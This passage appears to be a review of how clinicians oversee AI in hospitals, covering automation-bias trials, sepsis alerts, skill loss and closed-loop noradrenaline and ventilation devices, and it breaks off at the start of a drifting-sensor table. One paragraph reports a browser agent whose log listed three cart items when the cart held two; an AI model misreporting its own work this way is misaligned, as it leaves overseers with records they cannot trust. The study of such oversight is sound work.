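| What the clinician saw | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
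| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare diagnosis (Spitzer and colleagues) | 69% to 75% | 10% to 19% |
| Ranked list of five (Spitzer and colleagues) | 20% to 37% | 12% to 25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 70% | 6% to 9% |
| Citation that seemed supportive (Chanda and colleagues) | 35% | 23% |
| No citation that seemed supportive (Chanda and colleagues) | 92% | 66% |

The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Chanda's include only cases where the advice could have changed the outcome, meaning wrong advice to physicians who had been right or correct advice to physicians who had been wrong. In her study, physicians who saw a supportive citation were more willing to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

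This willingness was mostly reasonable. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supportive source, and on 66% of the others. But the remaining errors in the first group come with a source that looks credible. With the misplaced sensor, for example, an AI could cite a genuine guideline that recommends a mean pressure of at least 65. That guideline is relevant to septic shock, but it is not evidence that the reading of 55 is correct.

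The citations may not have caused all of this effect. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already convinced by the answer may have rated its sources more highly. No group saw the answers without citations, and the 35% figure comes from 23 decisions. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign good citations, irrelevant citations or no citations to right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

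In the diagnostic trials by Everett, Spitzer and Chanda, clinicians with AI did no better on average than the AI alone. They gained no more by catching its errors than they lost by rejecting its good advice. Written cases favour the AI because they contain everything it needs, but the result is still a reason to consider the right-hand column of the table as well as the left.

### Confidence signals and reminders to think again

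A confidence display is meant to direct clinicians' limited attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong, which works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In a theoretical paper, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) warns that a display that ignores missing data or the limits of the evidence may reassure clinicians without improving their judgement. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a user study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs, suggests that displaying probabilities may have made participants more likely to be misled by wrong predictions.

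The newest controlled trial combined a confidence signal with a reminder that the AI makes mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) calls this a behavioural nudge, a change in presentation that steers people but leaves them free to choose. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, each evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations.

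Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, followed by a coloured signal for the particular case. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average rating determines the colour. The signal is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above this but below 100%, and green if it is 100%. A warning about AI errors stays on the screen even when the signal is green.

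Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any of these remedies, but it is an average over three cases with flawed recommendations and three with correct ones. If the nudge had no effect on the correct cases, it raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If it also made physicians doubt good advice, scores on the correct cases fell and the gain on the flawed ones was larger. The light was green only for complete confidence, so some correct recommendations may well have had an orange one. A hospital would need to know the detection rate and the false override rate before adopting the nudge, and neither can be calculated from this average.

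It is also unclear which part of the nudge worked. The reminder about accuracy was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more cautious but couldn't show them which recommendations to doubt. The coloured signal could, because three models had in effect checked each recommendation before the physician did. This may work especially well for errors that researchers have written into a text, which other models might spot more easily than the mistakes that models tend to make themselves. In the case of the misplaced sensor, all three models would receive the same false pressure of 55, so the signal could be green.

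### Training

Training should teach clinicians where an AI fails and how to check it. The evidence so far mainly shows that training isn't enough, since flawed advice still misled the trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The nudge trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much training helps.

General warnings could easily make clinicians reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. The scoping review found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced how readily they accepted its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies, so a course that only makes them more suspicious would probably have this effect. Practice with specific failures seems more promising, because students in the life-support experiment reacted strongly to seeing the aid fail. For example, an intensive care unit could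 show staff what its own dosing software recommends when a sensor hangs too low.

Medical schools have begun to try practical exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. A proper test would assign some clinicians to receive training and others not to, and give both groups the same mix of right and wrong AI advice.

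### Time, and AI that acts first

Several of these remedies take time that intensive care doctors may not have. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who made their own judgment first took an average of 688 seconds per case, 57 seconds more than the others. The gap was 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure. Choosing a dose takes less time than writing up a diagnosis, but a doctor who receives a recommendation every 75 seconds can't make an independent decision before each one. She could still do this for the most important decisions, such as starting noradrenaline or doubling the dose.

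Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step ones in the radiology trial averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare diagnosis, so reading one would probably take most of a minute. Greengrass notes that a clinician may have little opportunity to question the AI's reasons before acting during a time-critical procedure. Training takes no time at the bedside, and a coloured signal takes only a glance, although a red one is useful only if someone then has time to examine the patient.

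None of these trials tested an AI that acts by itself. Asking clinicians to judge first doesn't work at level 2, because the pump changes the dose without waiting for their judgment. Explanations and confidence signals could still help a nurse who is watching the pump, but she would have to read them while the drug takes effect. At level 3 nobody is watching the screen, so a red signal helps only if it alerts someone, and staff would read an explanation only when they audit the record later. Training remains useful at every level, but it has to teach clinicians to notice problems and take over instead of judging advice.

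The closest evidence on reviewing an AI's work after it has acted comes from outside medicine. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old display.

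In an earlier round of the same research, the agent ordered food for a participant, and its log listed three items added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Someone auditing the noradrenaline pump the next morning could make the same mistake, because its log would show a pressure of 55 and a sensible increase in the dose.

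## Observation of AI in routine hospital use

In routine hospital use, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows in advance which AI outputs are wrong. The software logs whether a doctor opened an alert and which button she pressed, but not whether she examined the patient first. Studies of routine use therefore rarely measure how often clinicians catch wrong outputs. But they cover far more patients than experiments do, under real workloads and with systems that have run for months or years.

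### Two sepsis alerts

Epic, whose records software many US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the estimate is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

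The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843, or about one in eight, had sepsis. It missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients, but not to 183 of them. A doctor who checked every flagged patient would have seen 38 patients for each one who had sepsis and had not been treated promptly.

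*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the same sepsis model in which AUCs varied between hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). When it flags a patient, the clinician can open the alert, see the analysis behind it and record whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports two years of results from five hospitals and says that one hospital's version sent alerts only after a sign of organ damage, at clinicians' request. These alerts come later but are probably easier to check, since the clinician can look up the abnormal result.

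| | Epic, first version | TREWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients screened | 38,455 | 469,419 |
| Share flagged | 18% | 7% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 25% |
| Alerts that clinicians evaluated | Not studied | 89% |
| Evaluated alerts that clinicians confirmed | Not studied | 38% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. However, only 2% of TREWS patients had sepsis, compared with 7% in Michigan. This made the task harder for TREWS in one respect, because false alerts usually make up a larger share of all alerts when a disease is rarer.

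### What a click reveals

Clinicians evaluated 53% of TREWS sepsis alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours. This response rate is high, but it doesn't show how carefully they checked the alerts. The log entry is the same whether a doctor selects "no sepsis" after examining the patient or only to clear the screen. The 38% confirmation rate doesn't show this either, because the rate would be low if careful doctors were rejecting mostly false alerts or if doctors were dismissing alerts out of habit.

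Researchers later applied the criteria for sepsis to the patients' records. Among the alerts that clinicians evaluated, they had confirmed 71% of those for patients who met the criteria and about 25% of those for other patients, the second figure being calculated from the totals. If a false alert counts as a wrong output, the detection rate was about 75% and the false override rate about 29%. Clinicians therefore distinguished between true and false alerts, though far from perfectly.

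These rates depend heavily on the criteria. Nearly half of the alerts that clinicians confirmed were for patients who did not meet the criteria. Some of these were presumably commission errors, in which a doctor accepted a false alert. In other cases, the doctor may have correctly recognized sepsis that the criteria missed, or may have treated an infection before it damaged any organs. Similarly, a doctor who dismissed a "true" alert may have been correct at the time if the patient developed sepsis later.

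A sepsis alert can influence the diagnosis later used to judge whether the alert was correct. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) used a common definition of sepsis that requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a doctor orders both because of a false alert, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Sepsis rates at the four health systems in the study stayed close to their historical levels, so the effect there was probably small.

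Response data also leave out the 1,772 of 9,805 sepsis cases that TREWS did not flag, because clinicians had no alert to answer. If doctors had come to rely on the alerts and treated these patients later than they would have without TREWS, those delays would be omission errors. A hospital could look for such delays by comparing how quickly unflagged sepsis patients received antibiotics before and after it installed TREWS.

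Deaths are a more meaningful outcome than clicks, but they don't show whether clinicians checked the alerts soundly. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports a 2022 finding that sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the TREWS alert. This comparison wasn't randomized. Clinicians more often dismissed alerts for sepsis patients who lacked the typical symptoms or were severely ill in other ways, and such patients may do worse however quickly a doctor responds. Statistical adjustment can reduce this difference but may not eliminate it.

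### The current versions

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients.

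False alerts are still common despite the new model's better accuracy. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The new model recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

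The cutoff score needed to detect 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one health system and 37 at another. A doctor who changes hospitals therefore can't assume that a score of 30 means the same thing at the new one.

Correct alerts can give useful notice. At the four sites, they came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Wong and colleagues took these orders as signs that clinicians had recognised the problem. They assessed the scores rather than how staff responded to them, so their study provides little evidence on whether clinicians' checks improved along with the model. They also pooled all wards, and cite earlier research suggesting that such models work better in emergency departments than in intensive care.

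Bayesian Health now sells TREWS commercially. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists a clearance decision for the company's sepsis device on 30 April 2026. Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that it was expanding its use of the company's platform after false alerts fell ten-fold and identified cases rose 46%. These are the hospital's own figures, and Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor* reports that the hospital has invested in the company, which gives it a financial interest in the results.

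If the figures are right, the clinician's task would change considerably. If 10 of every 100 old alerts were correct, a ten-fold fall in false alerts and a 46% rise in correct ones would leave about 9 false alerts and 15 correct ones for the same patients. Most alerts would then be correct, and doctors would waste much less time. But false alerts would also be rarer, and laboratory research suggests that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

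Another AI alert system goes further by automatically activating the rapid response team, a group of staff who hurry to patients who are getting worse. Cheng (2026) summarises a study of this system by Nahass and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*. The alerts were associated with fewer deaths in hospital and more calls to the team. This association is encouraging, but it doesn't prove on its own that the alerts saved lives.

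With this system, the team sets out without anyone at the bedside having to accept the alert first. The team then checks the alert at the bedside before any treatment has changed, so a false alert mostly wastes the team's time. This seems a relatively safe place to remove a human decision. However, a hospital would also want to know whether nurses become slower to call the team for patients the software has not flagged.

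### Use falls during a shift

Clinicians may also stop consulting a system that works well. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several large language models. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the software. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% of cases over the study.

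The odds that a doctor opened the software also fell by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%) with each additional hour on shift. A doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later. Doctors were more likely to use it when they needed a radiology consultation.

Yesil plausibly attributes the decline to fatigue, but an association with hours worked doesn't establish the cause. The department may have been busier late in shifts, or doctors may have had simpler decisions left to make. The software didn't measurably shorten patients' stays, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units, so doctors may also have concluded it wasn't worth opening.

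The researchers found no adverse events, but this doesn't show that doctors caught the software's errors. If about 1 output in 100 was wrong and doctors often didn't open the software, they could have seen only a handful of wrong outputs in four weeks.

The SHAKED figures don't measure whether doctors keep accepting the software's output while skipping the optional step of checking it. That is more worrying than ignoring the software, because a doctor who ignores it can't be misled by it. In the TREWS records, clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with sepsis in the evening and at night than during the day. They were also less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. A hospital that tests its clinicians only on quiet mornings would probably overestimate how well they check.

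### What a draft leaves out

Language models also draft discharge summaries and clinical notes for a clinician to review and sign. The reviewer can check a draft's statements against the record far more easily than they can find its omissions, and some omitted facts aren't in the record at all.

Suppose an AI drafts the discharge summary for a premature baby and correctly states the baby's weight, feeding schedule and dose of a heart medicine. The day before, a nurse watched the father draw up twice the right dose and planned to practise with him again, but she told a colleague and didn't write it down. The doctor who signs the summary can confirm the weight and the dose in a minute. But nothing in the summary would prompt her to ask about the father, and she wouldn't learn of his mistake even if she read the entire record.

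Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight asymmetry" for a situation in which someone has to verify an AI output without enough time, knowledge or authority to do it. In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, they examine this problem in the discharge of newborns by analysing 64 Reddit threads, mostly from nursing and medical communities. Contributors said that a baby's readiness for discharge depends on knowledge spread across records, different professionals, bedside observation and the family, while responsibility for the decision could fall on one person.

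The researchers did not observe AI writing discharge summaries. Their main evidence on AI documentation comes from four threads in two online communities, where people said they drafted faster with AI, then checked the text against the sources and corrected it. Some said they had to reconstruct clinical reasoning missing from the text. These accounts explain how omissions can escape a reviewer but can't show how often they do. The prescribing experiment is consistent with this explanation, since students with faulty software made more omission errors than commission errors.

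Linking each sentence to its source in the record would make the written statements easier to check, but it would not reveal omissions. A fixed list of required items, such as whether the parents have shown that they can give the medicine, could make some omissions visible as blanks, but only for items that somebody had thought to include.

To find out how often staff sign faulty AI drafts, a hospital would have to keep the original drafts and have a reviewer compare a sample of them, and of the signed versions, with the full record. Counting the staff's edits would not be enough. To find omissions, the reviewer would also need to ask the nurses and the patient's family what the document should have contained.

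Atiku and colleagues recommend measuring how much checking work remains before a hospital treats AI drafting as extra capacity. If a draft saves ten minutes of writing but needs six minutes of checking, the clinician gains four. If her manager then gives her ten minutes of new work, she has no time left to check the draft. Contributors to two of the threads predicted something like this.

### Unaided skill in colonoscopy

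Time and information do little to help a clinician check an AI's output if she can no longer do the task herself. The closest clinical evidence on this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can point out suspicious spots during the procedure. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

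Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several centres introduced it. The detection rate in these examinations fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. Gan and Gan point out that the study was observational and cannot distinguish a loss of skill from changes in effort, patient mix or other conditions.

Both rival explanations are plausible. Once a centre has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may have fewer adenomas than those they examined before. A doctor used to the software may also search less carefully when it is off, even though she could still find the adenomas if she tried. The difference between lost skill and reduced effort matters because lost skill needs training, while reduced effort might need only a reminder or more time. Researchers could rule out changes in the patients by showing the same doctors comparable sets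 of recorded examinations before and after a period with AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, and cites only this before-and-after study as evidence. The review's last search was in August 2026, but its author picked studies selectively, so it may have left out others.

AI could still improve colonoscopy overall even if it weakens unaided skill. The same review describes two randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A centre that gained 9 to 14 percentage points in examinations with AI and lost 6 in those without would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies and patients. Neither trial measured whether fewer people developed or died of cancer.

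Patients are at risk when doctors examine them without AI or when the AI misses their adenomas. When the AI marks nothing, the doctor checks its output by searching the image herself, which is the same task as an unaided examination. If she has become worse at that task, she has also become worse at catching adenomas the AI misses. Budzyń and colleagues measured examinations with the AI off, so the size of the effect when it is on is unknown. It could be larger than the effect on unaided examinations, because a doctor may search less carefully when she knows the AI is on.

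The same reasoning applies to noradrenaline. A doctor who has not chosen a dose herself for a year may still recognise that 0.75 is dangerous for a patient who needs 0.10, but she may be unsure whether 0.20 is too high. Bainbridge described this loss of practice in process plants, and it could also affect a clinician who only approves doses, even if the system never goes down.

### How to measure whether the skill is still there

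Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers on new cases for which independent experts have established the answers. If real errors are too rare, the organisation can run a seeded-error test, planting known errors in otherwise correct cases. Reviewers take the test with and without the automated aid, and the organisation records both false alarms and misses.

They combine the two rates into one measure of how well someone tells wrong outputs from acceptable ones, called d′ ("d prime"):

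d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of acceptable outputs rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who rejects both kinds of output equally often has a d′ of 0, however many she rejects. The measure can be applied to some of the results from surgery, intensive care and sepsis alerts.

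| Judgement | Wrong outputs rejected | Acceptable outputs rejected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgeons, AI incision guidance | 39% | 23% | 0.5 |
| Hospital clinicians, TREWS alerts | about 75% | about 29% | 1.2 |
| Intensive care doctors, simulated sepsis doses | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |

d′ depends on how obvious the errors are as well as on skill, and the unsafe sepsis doses were extreme, so intensive care doctors are not necessarily three times as skilled as surgeons. To detect a loss of skill, a hospital has to test the same staff on equally difficult cases each time.

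The tests can also show whether people make good use of the aid. In Gan and Gan's model, the square of the doctor's d′ and the square of the aid's d′ add up to the square of their combined d′. If a doctor working alone has a d′ of 1.5 and the aid alone has 2, together they should reach 2.5, since 1.5² + 2² = 2.5². A lower result would mean that the doctor and the aid rely partly on the same evidence, as they would if both read the pressure from the misplaced sensor, or that she defers to the aid when she should trust herself.

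A useful test needs many cases. With 100 wrong and 100 acceptable outputs, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 in one example, which is precise enough to detect a collapse in skill but not a gradual decline over a few months. An intensive care unit can hardly give every doctor 200 cases several times a year, so it would have to pool results across staff or test over longer intervals.

Gan and Gan also want organisations to measure how fast skills fade and how long retraining takes, because training that starts after the software fails comes too late for the first patients. In their hypothetical example, staff lose 10% of their capability each period, such as a month, and new training first helps after four periods, so staff must start 37% above the required level to avoid falling below it before then. A hospital could estimate its own numbers from repeated tests and training records.

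Gan and Gan suggest three rules modelled on those for nuclear reactor operators: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test without the aid, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. A reactor operator who misses the required shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, because hours of practice don't guarantee that someone can still find an error.

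An organisation can also compensate for reviewers' weaker skill during an outage by accepting more false alarms. In one simulated example, reviewers without the aid catch 50% of errors when they reject 5% of acceptable outputs, and 79% when they reject 20%. In intensive care, this could mean asking for a second opinion on more doses while the software is down, if enough senior doctors are available.

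### How little of this comes from intensive care

Gan and Gan's evidence of weaker unaided performance comes from colonoscopy and aviation, and *Augmentation or erosion?* uses the same colonoscopy study as its evidence on skill. Neither paper offers a comparable measurement from intensive care. Researchers would need units where doctors had used AI routinely for long enough to lose practice, and such units appear to be uncommon.

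*Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues, 2025) examined 34 systematic reviews of the field published between 2017 and 2025. All but one covered software that predicts outcomes or warns early of deterioration. Only eight covered treatment or decision support, the category closest to recommending a noradrenaline dose.

Żerdziński and colleagues rated how far the technology had progressed on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 is a research prototype that works on stored data, level 1 is software connected to hospital systems, level 2 is supervised use by clinicians, and level 3 is regulated or operational use in routine care. These levels describe how established the technology is, not how automated it is. The ratings clustered in the low to middle part of the scale, and the reviews contained no evidence of routine, regulated use. The ratings are fairly generous,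 because the researchers based each one on the best-conducted review in its area, even if most of the research there was less advanced.

Reported AUCs for predicting outcomes ranged from 0.54 to 0.99. The reviews rarely covered calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk get worse. They also rarely covered whether the software was useful to clinicians, let alone whether clinicians noticed its mistakes.

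Reviews lag behind practice. Żerdziński and colleagues searched in December 2025, before Bayesian Health's device was cleared, and hospital-wide tools such as Epic's can run in intensive care without anyone studying them there separately. In *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024) had already called AI's arrival in acute care "slow, stuttering and uneven" and noted that few algorithms had been shown to improve clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes. One reason they give is that developers train models on past records, which often differ in quality and availability from the data a hospital has in real time.

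A unit that is about to install an AI dosing system can still test how well its doctors choose doses and spot errors without the software. After a year of routine use, it could no longer obtain that baseline.

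## Closed-loop devices in intensive care

Some devices in intensive care already change a patient's treatment without waiting for approval. Ventilators adjust how much air and oxygen they deliver, and pumps have adjusted noradrenaline doses in several trials. Festor and colleagues put closed-loop drug dosing at level 2, because a clinician sets the target and watches continuously. They put ventilators that automatically wean patients off breathing support at level 3. These devices are the closest real example of what happens to clinicians' checks when the machine acts first.

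### How the loop works

Many machines hold one of their own settings steady, as when a ventilator keeps the oxygen concentration at the value a clinician has chosen. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes this from physiological closed-loop control, in which the machine regulates something about the patient, such as the oxygen level in her blood. Only the physiological kind takes over a clinical decision. For the woman with septic shock, the loop would work like this:

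1. Sensor: a sensor connected to the tube in her artery measures her blood pressure.
2. Estimate: software filters out disturbances, such as movement, and estimates her mean pressure.
3. Control rule: the software compares the estimate with the target of 65 mmHg and calculates a dose.
4. Action: the pump delivers the dose, her pressure changes, and the sensor measures it again.
5. Limits: the software keeps the dose, and the speed at which it changes, within a set range.
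6. Alarm: the device alerts staff when it reaches a limit or detects a fault.
7. Return to manual control: after a fault, the device switches to a simpler fallback mode, such as a constant dose, until someone takes over.

A common control rule is the proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller. If e is the target minus the measured pressure, then

dose = starting dose + P × e + I × (sum of e over time) + D × (rate of change of e)

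where P, I and D are constants that engineers choose. The P term responds to the present gap and the D term to how fast the gap is changing. The I term removes small gaps that persist, because the sum keeps growing, and the dose with it, for as long as the reading stays below 65. A PID controller therefore keeps raising the dose until the reading is back on target, even if the reading is wrong.

### Fixed rules and learned models

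The devices with trial evidence mostly follow rules that people wrote in advance.

| System | What it adjusts or recommends | How it decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SmartCare | Breathing support during weaning | An automated weaning protocol |
| INTELLiVENT-ASV | Size and rate of breaths, airway pressure, oxygen | Formulas and target ranges |
| Closed-loop noradrenaline pumps in trials | Noradrenaline dose | PID control, predictive rules or fuzzy logic |
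| AI Clinician (recommends only) | Fluid and noradrenaline doses | A strategy learned from patient records |

Fuzzy logic also uses written rules, but with gradual categories. A pressure of 63 can count as partly "low" and partly "on target", and the controller blends the responses to both.

Experience with fixed rules may not carry over to learned models. A nurse knows that a rule-based pump should raise the dose when the reading drops below 65, so if the dose falls instead, she can tell that something is wrong. A learned system might lower the dose because of some pattern in its training records, so a surprising dose gives her less reason to suspect a fault. Its designers also can't inspect its rule line by line, which makes it harder to predict what it will do with an unusual patient. Sensor faults endanger patients with both kinds of system, because both act on the readings they receive.

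### Automated ventilation

The systematic review *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes* found that staff intervened at the ventilator less often with SmartCare and with INTELLiVENT-ASV. They also took fewer blood samples to measure oxygen and carbon dioxide with SmartCare, and spent less time at the ventilator with ASV, the simpler predecessor of INTELLiVENT-ASV. The review also found that studies seldom reported safety and haven't sufficiently examined staff workload.

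Fewer interventions save clinicians work, but some of that work also helped them check the device's readings. INTELLiVENT-ASV relies on a light sensor for blood oxygen and on the carbon dioxide in exhaled air, and a blood sample can show when either is misleading. Under the trial protocol *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, staff shift the ventilator's target to compensate if carbon dioxide in the blood differs from the exhaled value by 5 mmHg or more, which they can detect only by taking a blood sample.

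Automation can also change who looks after the ventilator. *Closed-Loop Versus Conventional Mechanical Ventilation in COVID-19 ARDS*, which was not a true randomised trial, found fewer manual changes with closed-loop ventilation and suggests that it lets inexperienced staff protect patients' lungs without exhaustive training. This could save lives during a pandemic, but staff who have never learned to set a ventilator themselves would probably struggle to notice when the machine sets it badly.

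The newest large trial is *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), known as ACTiVE. Sinnige and colleagues randomly assigned patients in seven Dutch and Swiss intensive care units to closed-loop ventilation with INTELLiVENT-ASV or to conventional ventilation under a protocol, and analysed 1,201 of them. The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. The median was 16.7 days with closed-loop ventilation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation, and the difference was not significant.

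The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal of the trial, reports that 37.2% of the closed-loop group and 36.5% of the conventional group had died by day 28. The device kept patients in a favourable range of settings more often, but only 13% of patients had enough data to judge this. Severe lack of oxygen was also less common with the device (16% compared with 21%), though the difference was no longer significant after researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. The conventional group received unusually attentive care, so the device might help more in hospitals with fewer or less experienced staff.

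The closed-loop group spent a median of 96% of their ventilated hours in the automated mode. Staff could override its presets at any time, so they evidently saw little reason to turn it off, but this doesn't show whether they would have noticed a malfunction. The trial also excluded patients whose blood oxygen the light sensor can't measure reliably, for example because of carbon monoxide poisoning. This was sensible for their safety, but it removed the patients most likely to have false readings.

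INTELLiVENT-ASV has one safeguard that doesn't depend on staff. During weaning it gradually reduces ventilator support, and it restores the previous level if the patient breathes too little or their oxygen level falls. The device only has to detect that the patient is doing worse, not that its decision was uncertain. This works because a mistake in weaning usually shows up quickly in the measurements and is easy to reverse. But a poor choice of fluid dose in sepsis may harm the kidneys days later, when no automatic step can undo it.

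### Closed-loop noradrenaline

The evidence on noradrenaline comes from much smaller trials. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomised trials with 215 patients in total.

| Patients | Number | Observation period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Septic shock, coming off noradrenaline | 39 | Until the drug stopped or the patient died |
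| Severe brain injury | 18 | 4 hours |
| After heart surgery | 37 | 2 hours |
| After high-risk abdominal surgery | 53 | 2 hours |
| During abdominal surgery | 30 | The operation |
| During abdominal or orthopaedic surgery, with automated fluids as well | 38 | The operation |

In the five trials other than the one in septic shock, patients spent 34 percentage points more of the time in the target pressure range when the device set the dose (95% confidence interval 20 to 47), and 18 points less time with low blood pressure. This large advantage isn't surprising, since the device only sets the dose, while a nurse has many other tasks. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a study of 12 surgical patients with no comparison group, the device kept systolic pressure within 10% of its target for a median of 92% of the operation.

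Patients did not clearly fare better. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found no significant difference in the total dose or in adverse events, and none of the trials that reported length of stay in intensive care found a significant difference in it. The trials were too small to rule out benefit or harm. For major adverse events, the confidence interval ran from an 85% reduction to more than a threefold increase.

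The paper's table places three of the five pooled trials in intensive care units, one of them with brain-injured patients, although the paper describes the results as coming only from surgical settings. The results are therefore somewhat more relevant to intensive care than the paper suggests. A bigger limitation is that each of the five trials has Joosten or Rinehart, who have worked on these systems together, as an author, so confirmation from an unconnected group would be valuable.

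The trial in septic shock is closest to the case of the woman with the misplaced sensor. *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* (Merouani et al., 2008) compared a fuzzy-logic controller with doctors' own decisions. Shock lasted a median of 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it, and patients received less noradrenaline. Survival at 28 days and time on the ventilator did not differ significantly. The trial measured the duration of shock as the time until the patient came off noradrenaline, so the controller may have lowered the dose more promptly than busy doctors did, without patients recovering sooner.

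None of these ventilation or noradrenaline trials reports measuring whether staff could notice a malfunction. They show how well the loop works when its parts work. *Use of a fully closed-loop ventilation mode in long-term ventilated ICU patients* (Arnal, Garnero and colleagues, 2012) comes a little closer by reporting how often and why staff stopped the automation in 100 patients. But this record includes only problems that someone noticed. To calculate a detection rate, researchers would have to create faults themselves, which they could do safely with a simulated patient.

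### A drifting sensor

Suppose the pump is holding the woman's pressure at 65 mmHg with 0.15 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute. The sensor then starts to drift, so that its reading falls 0.5 mmHg further below her real pressure each minute. Each increase of 0.05 in the dose raises her pressure by 10 mmHg, and the pump's upper limit is 0.25. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the short delay before the drug acts.

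| Minutes | Pressure on the screen | Real pressure | Dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 65 | 65 | 0.15 |
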